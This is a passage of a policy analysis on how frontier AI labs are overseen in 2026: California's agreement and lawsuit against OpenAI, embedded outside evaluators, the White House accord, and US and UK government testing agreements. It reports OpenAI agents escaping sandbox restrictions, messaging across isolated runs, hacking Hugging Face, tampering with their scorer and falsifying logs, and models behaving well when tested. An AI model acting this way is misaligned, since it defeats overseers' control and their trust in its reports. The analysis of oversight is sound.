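Neither OpenAI nor the attorneys general appear to have answered the campaign's September criticisms directly. But Bonta announced a formal investigation of the company that month and then served a subpoena demanding information about security incidents involving its models, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, a company spokesman said that OpenAI looked forward to providing the information.

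Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accused the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests. The Los Angeles Times reported that his office complained OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions". OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it would keep sharing information with his office.

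He filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court, where disputes under the 2025 agreement also belong. But neither news report mentions the agreement, and the claims they describe rest on laws that apply to businesses generally. Bonta also needed a subpoena to pursue his questions, although the agreement entitled him to quarterly meetings with executives. Officials with no such agreement were demanding answers too. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states.

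All this suggests that the agreement added little to Bonta's existing powers when something went wrong. He may be keeping the agreement in reserve, since it preserves each side's rights in other litigation. It is also probably easier to prove that OpenAI ran an unsafe test than that its directors put money ahead of humanity.

### Elections, new directors and a share listing

Both attorney general posts were up for election in November 2026. A new attorney general inherits California's agreement, because Bonta's office made it on behalf of the people of the state, and OpenAI cannot end it without the state's written consent. But an attorney general who loses interest could skip the meetings, ignore breaches, or end the agreement jointly with OpenAI without a vote in the legislature. He or she could also settle or drop the lawsuit.

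California also has a large financial interest in OpenAI's success. The Los Angeles Times cites an August finding that the state had attracted $366 billion of venture capital for the industry in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. An attorney general who stopped OpenAI's main product could expect objections from the officials who write the state's budget.

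Delaware provides some protection, since different voters choose its attorney general and either official can sue alone. But both officials depend on the Foundation. California's agreement lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the Foundation's Class N stock, and with it the power to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general should get 21 days' notice of such a change of control and could sue to prevent it, but the agreement gives California's attorney general no veto. The Foundation's board, which shares nine of its ten members with the company, could therefore weaken the oversight of both attorneys general with a single decision.

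Turnover on the board is a less visible risk. Only Altman and Adam D'Angelo remain from the board of November 2023. If Kolter left, his successor as chair would also have to stay off the company's board, but the attorneys general would have no say in the choice. The agreements do not protect the executives who handle safety day to day. OpenAI's previous head of safety systems announced his departure in July, days before the attack on Hugging Face, and Jain held the post by the time the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

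OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. New shareholders would have no vote on the committee. They could help remove the company's directors, which takes two-thirds of the shareholder vote, though shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes the removal with its 26%, the others need

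0.667 / 0.74 ≈ 0.90,

or about 90% of the remaining votes. Suppose new share issues cut the Foundation's stake to 15%. The figure then falls to about 78%, which is still demanding, and the Foundation would choose the replacements anyway.

The terms of the listing could do more harm than the new shareholders, and those terms can change late, as Anthropic's did. OpenAI would need the Foundation's written approval to issue most new stock that carries a vote on directors, but it might not have to give California 21 days' notice of an ordinary listing that left control and the Class N rights unchanged. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the powers of the Foundation and the committee will survive. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked earlier what would preserve the Foundation's independence (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025).

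If OpenAI went public, its share price could also fall the same day the committee held back a major model. The people losing money would include the employees whose threat to leave brought Altman back.

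## Outside evaluators inside AI companies and the White House accord

OpenAI's safety committee and the attorneys general depend heavily on what the company tells them. In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who could inspect the companies directly. The evaluators' right to inspect comes from their contracts with the companies, but neither company has announced a contract that lets evaluators halt anything.

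### The September offer

On September 12, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, the one step it could take on its own.

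The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026) reproduces the post in which Amodei promised evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" to Anthropic's systems. The evaluators would verify that the company followed its own safety measures, report on incidents and assess models during training. Access during training matters because a finished model may recognise a test and behave well for it.

Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's risk teams. They could talk to employees directly and publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings just because they made it look bad. Amodei compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which a regulator's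 staff work alongside the bank's employees.

He also hoped that evaluators would help companies trust one another. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that voluntary standards would work better with "the verifiability provided by permanent embedded evaluators". If two companies agreed to slow down, each would have reason to suspect the other of cheating, and outside evaluators working in both companies could reassure them.

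Altman called the evaluators a good idea and said OpenAI would also give them employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Days later, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence", Reuters reported.

The offer was much clearer about access and publication than about money. Anthropic later said that evaluators should own no shares in it and should not depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. This excludes a firm that depends on Anthropic's fees, but someone still has to pay the evaluators for as long as the "permanent" arrangement lasts.

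### What METR and Redwood saw at OpenAI

Outsiders had already tried this kind of inspection after the July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other AI developers. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises a UN scientific panel's account of what happened. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's training runs and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions and exchanged messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart. They broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, and no human directed the individual steps. They also altered the program that scored them and falsified their activity logs. After OpenAI wiped their message board, they built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting.

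OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigate. They planned to spend two days at the company. According to Reuters, they spent six days there over three visits and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Under the original plan, they would have had to write their report from the less complete set. The delay may have been innocent, but a company could deliberately obstruct an inspection in the same way without refusing a request.

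The researchers could notice gaps in what OpenAI gave them, but they probably could not independently confirm that the final set was complete. They also could not assume the logs were accurate, because the agents had falsified some of them.

OpenAI also redacted nonpublic information from METR and Redwood's report. METR and Redwood said they had changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also admitted that some of their drafting and redaction decisions reflected a worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. This is a mild form of the soft pressure on auditors that Saurous described to California's senators. OpenAI didn't have to ask for gentler treatment, because the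 investigators knew the next company could decline to let them in.

Reuters does not say who paid for the work. METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. If it followed that practice here, OpenAI's influence came from its control of access rather than fees.

Embedded evaluators would have been on site in May, when OpenAI's engineers first saw some of the unauthorised traffic, but that might not have helped. The engineers had full access and still did not understand what the traffic meant until an audit in July, so evaluators could easily have missed it too. But evaluators would at least have had a duty to look, and they would not have been trying to release a model.

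### Who controls the report

Anthropic and OpenAI soon sought more control over publication than their September statements suggested. Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had wanted strict editorial control as recently as October 5. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators work, and another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

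The fear is reasonable, since few organisations have the skill to do this work and several companies want them. But a trade secret may also be evidence that a model is dangerous. How a company trained a model, for example, may be commercially valuable and also explain why the model deceives its users. If the company decides whether secrecy or safety takes priority, it can hide a bad finding without disputing it.

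Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it did not want approval over the full text, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. But Reuters saw an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. How much such a clause restricts evaluators depends largely on who defines "confidential".

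In September, evaluators had issued a public letter setting out their own minimum conditions, which were independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. In mid-October, METR proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff. This request conflicts directly with the proposal to have company employees observe the evaluators, because an employee may be reluctant to describe a safety failure in front of a colleague who is taking notes.

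Anthropic raised a different problem when it chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report". But Accenture and Anthropic had announced a partnership in December 2025 to help large companies adopt Claude. Accenture is big enough not to depend on the partnership, but Faculty's managers would know that a damning report could cost their parent company sales.

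Even an evaluator with no such ties needs the company's goodwill. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A company that chooses its own inspectors can also avoid conflict by choosing agreeable ones, and nobody outside would know whom it passed over.

### The contracts by December

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on October 15. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. If METR considers a redaction excessive, it can object publicly without revealing the hidden text,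 so readers would know about the disagreement but couldn't tell which side was right.

Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of Anthropic's models are off limits to the evaluators. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. According to Clubic, Anthropic generally tries to share these details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR must keep this team's work from its own researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

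METR has the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. In October, six people from one organisation had the employee-level access that Amodei had promised.

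OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16, the day California sued it. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can see model checkpoints (versions saved at different points in training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, but only "based on what each evaluation needs". An evaluator with an Anthropic-style employee pass can follow up a suspicion that nobody had when the contract was signed, whereas an assessor at OpenAI may first have to negotiate for more access with the company it suspects.

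The four assignments differ a good deal. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training. Goodfire will help analyse and debug models during training. It will publish what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its work sounds closer to consulting than to inspection.

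Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) shows most clearly how short the programme may be. A team of six will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. They will look for this in training, in evaluations and in OpenAI's internal use of the models, and ask whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This right is useful because readers who know what an evaluator could not examine are less likely to assume that a report that found no problems means the company has none.

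NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that it falls short of Altman's pledge, but praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. In December, Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* extended the criticism to both companies, saying their commitment had "not entirely survived contact with reality". He attributes this partly to their need to protect intellectual property, which affects even a company with nothing else to hide.

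Amodei no longer wants to rely on voluntary access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he confirms that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and proposes that legislation include them. A statute could require access from companies that would never offer it, and a new chief executive could not cancel the requirement.

### The White House accord

The closest thing to a common rule is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and leading AI executives signed on September 29. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes its four layers of protection: a company monitors its risks through internal controls, outside auditors or evaluators assess whether the controls work, internal teams address the risks they find, and an independent board committee oversees the findings and the response.

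Suppose an outside evaluator finds that a new model can break into hospital networks. The evaluator reports this to the company, an internal team works on a fix, and the board committee reviews the team's response. The company then decides whether to do more tests or restrict the release. Outsiders take part only at the start. The company could release the model anyway and arguably still comply with the accord.

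The accord has no legal force, though Trump has called it "morally binding". It names no agency to judge whether companies comply, which was one of Cato's objections. It also sets no penalty for a breach and no deadline for bringing in evaluators, and it gives no one outside a company the power to stop work. A later president could ignore it without repealing anything, and a later chief executive could do so without breaking a law.

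Desai criticises the accord for not defining who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Her firm, Schellman, sells AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter qualifications, but the Faculty case shows that the gap is real. The accord would not stop an AI company from hiring an evaluator whose parent sells that AI company's products.

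The accord may nonetheless have had some effect. OpenAI said its November programme supported its commitments under it. Mowshowitz finds this worrying because OpenAI cited the accord rather than Altman's earlier, much stronger pledge. A weak common standard can help a company retreat from a stronger promise while still claiming to keep its word.

### From a desk to a power to stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues accept embedded evaluators as a good step but argue that they are weaker than bank supervisors. A bank supervisor does not depend on the bank for pay, so the bank cannot cut off that pay over a disagreement. The supervisor can also escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and can then freeze a product or block a dividend. An evaluator with a desk at the company and a right to publish has neither that independence nor those powers, and the training run may be over before the evaluator's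 report comes out.

They propose to add the missing powers in three stages: publication, contract and law.

A company can begin just by publishing information. It would name the person responsible for each major decision and list who can stop training, a release or a running agent, and who can override them. It would also publish how long each new system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. A widening gap between the two would suggest that the company was starting new models before anyone had dealt with the problems in the old ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask only for this stage at first, partly because it reveals little to competitors and does not require anyone to slow down.

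The contract would turn the evaluator into a supervisor. All participating companies would pay into a pooled fund, so that no company paid its own inspectors. The supervisor would take a concern to a named senior person, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor could also stop three kinds of action:

- starting a training run that uses more than a stated amount of computing power;
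- releasing a model above a stated level of capability;
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox, the sealed environment that OpenAI's agents escaped in July.

The person with this power would not report to the chief executive. The contract would specify what evidence a stop requires, allow a fast appeal, and let only the independent body extend a short emergency stop. The power would take effect only once an agreed number of companies had joined, so that signing first would not put a company at a disadvantage. Many treaties similarly require a minimum number of ratifications before they enter into force.

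Starting with a contract has some precedent. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread about them and could suspend or expel those that failed. Supervision later became statutory. Suspension or expulsion was a strong sanction, though, because members needed one another to settle payments. AI companies don't need their rivals in that way, so Rosenbacke and colleagues want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to make supervision a condition of doing business.

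The plan is vaguest about the independent body, which does not yet exist. An outline of its duties limits it to judging and publishing companies' answers about who holds control, and expressly denies it the power to stop anything. Yet the rules for the contract rely on the same body to extend an emergency stop. Either the body needs more authority than the outline gives it, or the contract needs another body to extend the stop. Three of the four people who wrote the paper disclose that they also work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends.

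A supervisor with the power to halt AI development might not use it either. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and had expressed concern for years, but it never took its strongest available step before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want the supervisor to record decisions not to act, and someone else to review them. This would make inaction easier to notice, although the reviewer might be just as timid.

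Law is the final stage because a contract is weakest when the company most wants to escape it. A company facing a halt to years of work could withdraw, restructure or move the work to another country. Rosenbacke and colleagues think a contract can build expertise while legislators write the law, but that only licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions would bind unwilling companies.

### Binding the next chief executive

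A contract binds the company rather than the person who signed it. If Amodei or Altman left tomorrow, his successor would inherit the company's agreements with METR, and a sale of the company's shares would normally leave them in place. A contract meant to last therefore has to make it difficult for a hostile successor to end it lawfully, move the work where the contract doesn't apply, or break it with little penalty.

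An outside evaluator's right of access needs a fixed term long enough to outlast a change of leadership. With a short arrangement like Apollo's four-month project at OpenAI, a new chief executive can simply let it finish and not arrange another. A promise of "permanent" access may be less secure than it sounds, because courts often allow either side to end a contract of indefinite length after reasonable notice. A five-year contract with no early exit would probably protect an evaluator better than a permanent one that the company could end on 60 days' notice.

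The term is worth little if the company can end the contract without cause, as many commercial contracts allow. Termination should require a serious breach, such as leaking a model, and an arbitrator should decide whether one occurred. Until then, the evaluators would keep their access or hand over to replacements from an agreed list. Otherwise, a company could accuse them of a breach just before a contentious release and remove them until after it.

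To deal with new owners, a change-of-control clause should require the company to make any buyer of its models accept the same terms before the sale closes. In ordinary contracts, such a clause often lets one side end the contract when the other changes owners, but an evaluator needs the contract to continue. The clause should also cover new subsidiaries and foreign affiliates, because a company could otherwise keep its contract with METR and quietly train its next model through one of them.

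Finally, somebody has to be willing and able to sue. METR could enforce its own contract, but it might hesitate to take one developer to court while it needed access to several others. It would also struggle to claim much in damages, because losing access to a model costs an evaluator little money even if the public loses a great deal. The contract should therefore provide for a court order restoring access, backed by a deposit of the kind Patell and Guest suggest. The deposit would have to be large, because forfeiting $10 million would cost Anthropic about 0.01% of the $81.3 billion it raised at its listing.

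A third party should also have standing (the right to sue) to enforce the contract. This could be a state attorney general, as in OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the independent body that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, or the other companies that signed. Those companies would watch a rival closely but might also sue to slow it down. The company and the evaluator should need the third party's consent to change or end the contract. Otherwise, a new chief executive and a compliant evaluator could agree to cancel it, and nobody else would have grounds to sue.

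These protections would also keep a poor or captured evaluator in place. A company stuck with incompetent inspectors for five years would have a fair complaint, and so would the public. To address this, the independent party could have the power to replace the evaluator without ending the right to inspect.

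## Government testing agreements in the United States and Britain

Government testers were examining unreleased models well before METR's staff began working in Anthropic's offices. The American and British testing institutes work under voluntary agreements that are looser than the contracts private evaluators now want. Both institutes kept their access when the governing party changed, but a legal duty to report to the US government ended after such a change.

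### What OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to in 2024

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 as a small office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's technical standards agency. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release.

No law required either company to sign. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) noted that the full agreements were not public. The announcement named no penalty for ignoring a test result and did not define which results would call for action. The institute therefore had a right to inspect, but its findings did not oblige anyone to act. The terms for ending the agreements are also secret, but it appears that a company could have stopped sharing its models, or the institute could have stopped testing, without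 legal consequence.

President Biden also made some reporting mandatory through an executive order in October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 calculations had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly, but never issued a final version. A final rule would have been harder to undo, because an agency normally has to publish a proposed repeal and take comments on it.

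### The order fell and the agreements stayed

Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's order, and he revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The institute survived because it was part of the Commerce Department and did not depend on the order. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware), he presented the new name as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security". CAISI kept testing models for much the same dangers, namely hacking and biological and chemical weapons.

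The agreements survived in altered form. NIST's May 2026 release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says CAISI renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not say which terms changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies now owe the government more or less than they did under Biden.

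The programme had grown, though. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that month, which raised the number of companies from two to five. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could see what a model would do for someone who had bypassed the safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

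Anthropic stayed in the testing agreements during a dispute with the US government. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk because it refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons, and two lawsuits were still open when CAISI announced the renegotiated agreements.

The centre's leadership was less stable. In April, the administration pushed out Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, after four days as director, reportedly over his ties to Anthropic. *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, Head Topics' summary of an Associated Press report, says Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months and puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre still had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing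 its research.

By then CAISI also had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains. The halt to published research matters more than the name. The centre may still have full access to the models, and its staff report informally to the White House, according to PBS News, but Congress and the public have much less chance of learning what it finds.

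### Britain's two changes of prime minister

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded Britain's AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when leading developers pledged to let governments test their models. Haven found that by June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had kept the pledge, but OpenAI was known only to have shared models it had already launched.

Labour won the general election that July and kept the institute. The new government also said it would introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but more than two years later it had not backed the institute with any such regulation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill. Either the government or a company can therefore end the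 testing arrangement.

Britain's Labour government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before Lutnick renamed the American institute. It told the institute to focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than questions such as free speech. The institute's work continued under a second Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham. *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, describes the institute as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, and with attracting skilled staff despite paying less than private companies.

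A decision in Washington interrupted the British institute's access. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, without letting the institute test it first, although American testers had seen it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British until US agencies had reviewed them. A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies".

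The institute regained access after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. British ministers never confirmed that it had lost access to anything beyond the one Anthropic model, so the interruption may have affected only that model. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, credited the restored access to weeks of talks with the US government and the developers, some at a gathering King Charles hosted in Scotland. By mid-October the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

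When asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Britain had honoured the arrangement through two changes of prime minister, but a foreign government had still been able to suspend it with a request.

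### The voluntary review of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed his own order on testing AI models before release. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that he had called off the signing of a nearly identical draft in late May, after the White House had already invited AI executives. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while the signed order allows up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some in the industry had wanted 14 days.

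The order's text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a review that works roughly as follows.

1. Agencies develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that standard. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the security of classified systems, decides.
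3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it goes to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government may choose those partners together.

The 30 days are a maximum with no minimum, so a developer that offered a single afternoon would still meet the order's terms. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. Under the order, nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models, so a developer can decline the review. A later clause rules out any right enforceable in court, so nobody can sue if the government skips the review.

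CAISI announced its three new agreements four weeks before the executive order. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) overlooks them when it calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release. The order gives intelligence officials a larger part than CAISI. The NSA decides which models are covered, and the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, is only consulted on the design. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) suggests the new assessments may build on CAISI's existing ones.

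It is hard to tell how far companies have complied. The White House finished the detailed framework by early August and invited companies to review it, but had still not published it in September. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the companies nor the government has to release results or even say who took part. Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted Astra and found the process "productive".

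OpenAI had already gone further than the order asks. On June 26 it released its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners instead of the public, and said the government had requested this. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch, though the order doesn't provide for any such approval. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review is voluntary in name only, because two weeks before OpenAI's limited launch the administration had used export controls to force two Anthropic models out of public use. The think tank is a consistent critic of Trump, but the sequence supports its reading, since OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that displeased the government.

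The order is no more durable than Biden's was, though. The next president can revoke it on their first day in office. An administration that wanted to keep the order but weaken the review could rewrite the unpublished framework without anyone outside noticing.

### Why the access lasted

The American testing agreements have no visible means of enforcement, yet they have lasted more than two years, while Biden's legally binding reporting duty lasted less than 15 months. Part of the reason is that the duty rested on an executive order, which a president can revoke with one signature, and Trump had promised voters he would revoke it. But he could have ended the testing agreements almost as easily, and his administration expanded them instead.

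One explanation is that testing is useful to both sides. The government learns early what a model can do, and the developer gets help from people with access to secret intelligence. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that CAISI's expertise complements the company's own testing, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Under the reporting duty, companies handed over information and got little back. The mutual benefit would also help explain why Anthropic kept its agreement during its fight with the Pentagon, though it also had good reason to avoid a second quarrel. Usefulness clearly isn't enough, since British testers were as useful in late September as in August, and the White House still asked companies to hold models back from them.

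Both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, and the new name may have protected the American centre more than any change in its work did. A narrower focus on security may also help explain why the institutes lasted, since an administration that dislikes regulation can defend tests for bioweapons more easily than research on bias. But Trump revoked the reporting duty even though it was also a national security measure, which rested on a defence statute and covered much the same dangers. The American centre's remit has not stayed narrow either. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices that the centre published in October 2026 with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed. Researchers were already worried about this problem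 when the institute still had "safety" in its name.

Political opposition explains the difference between the two cases better than expense does. Ten million dollars a year is trivial for the federal government, but a few companies' reports would also have cost little, and the Center for American Progress calls the regulations in Biden's order small. People who object to regulation on principle will object to a compulsory report however short it is, but they have much less reason to attack an agreement that a company can leave. On this account, the access lasted partly because it could not force a developer to do anything, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to add a power to halt.

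Two countries are too few to show whether testing agreements survive changes of leadership. The institutes' names, the leadership and the models' capabilities all changed within a couple of years, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one change. Britain's experience is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Labour never opposed the institute it inherited. The two cases aren't independent, since both institutes rely largely on the same American companies and one of them evidently needs the US government's tolerance. A government that came to power hostile to testing itself would provide better evidence, but neither country has had one.

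### Mandatory testing without a veto

OpenAI proposed in June 2026 to make the American tests compulsory. Its blueprint for a federal law would establish CAISI permanently. Once the centre had enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

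This would improve on the present agreements because a new president could not revoke a statute by order, and the public would learn what the testers had found. But *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, argues that an evaluator that cannot withhold permission is not really a gate. Khan compares it to a "well-funded government red team" (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) with a duty to disclose. She thinks disclosure, together with liability for severe harm, is workable for most risks but fails for the worst ones, because a lawsuit cannot undo a biological attack.

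Her sharpest objection is that a model ships if the regulator is too busy to meet the deadline, so the rule is weakest when the centre is most overloaded. CAISI's record gives some idea of how soon that might happen. It averaged about two evaluations a month, even if all of its first 40 or so took place after August 2024. On September 22, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models. The blueprint doesn't say how long the deadline would be, but if it were 30 days and CAISI worked no faster, the centre could easily have missed it for one of the three.

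A hostile administration could also undermine the testing requirement without repealing it. If it left CAISI too short of staff to finish evaluations by the deadline, every model would be free to launch. It might not even need to rely on the deadline, because the duty to submit models begins only when CAISI has enough capacity, and the blueprint doesn't specify who decides that it has. Khan notes that a draft House bill implies funding of roughly $100 million a year, about ten times the centre's reported budget. She expects most of the strain to come from competing with AI companies for experts and from building classified computing systems.

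Khan suggests that a missed deadline could instead trigger a limited extension. This would remove the incentive to underfund the centre, but an administration with a grudge against one developer could then stall that company's releases until the extension ended. She accepts that OpenAI's design has the legitimate aim of keeping a single government censor from standing between a company and the public.

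Eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Anthropic made the opposite choice and proposed tests modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Under the proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

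## Shutdown by federal order: the June 2026 export controls and the AI Kill Switch Act

In June 2026, days after Amodei called for a law letting the US government block dangerous models, the government, still without such a law, used export controls to force Anthropic to switch off its two newest models. Export controls restrict what American companies may send abroad or disclose to foreigners. In July, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the Department of Homeland Security a shutdown power specifically for AI.

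### Eighteen days in June

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Anthropic made Fable 5 public with strong safeguards against misuse by hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to the think tank CEPA.

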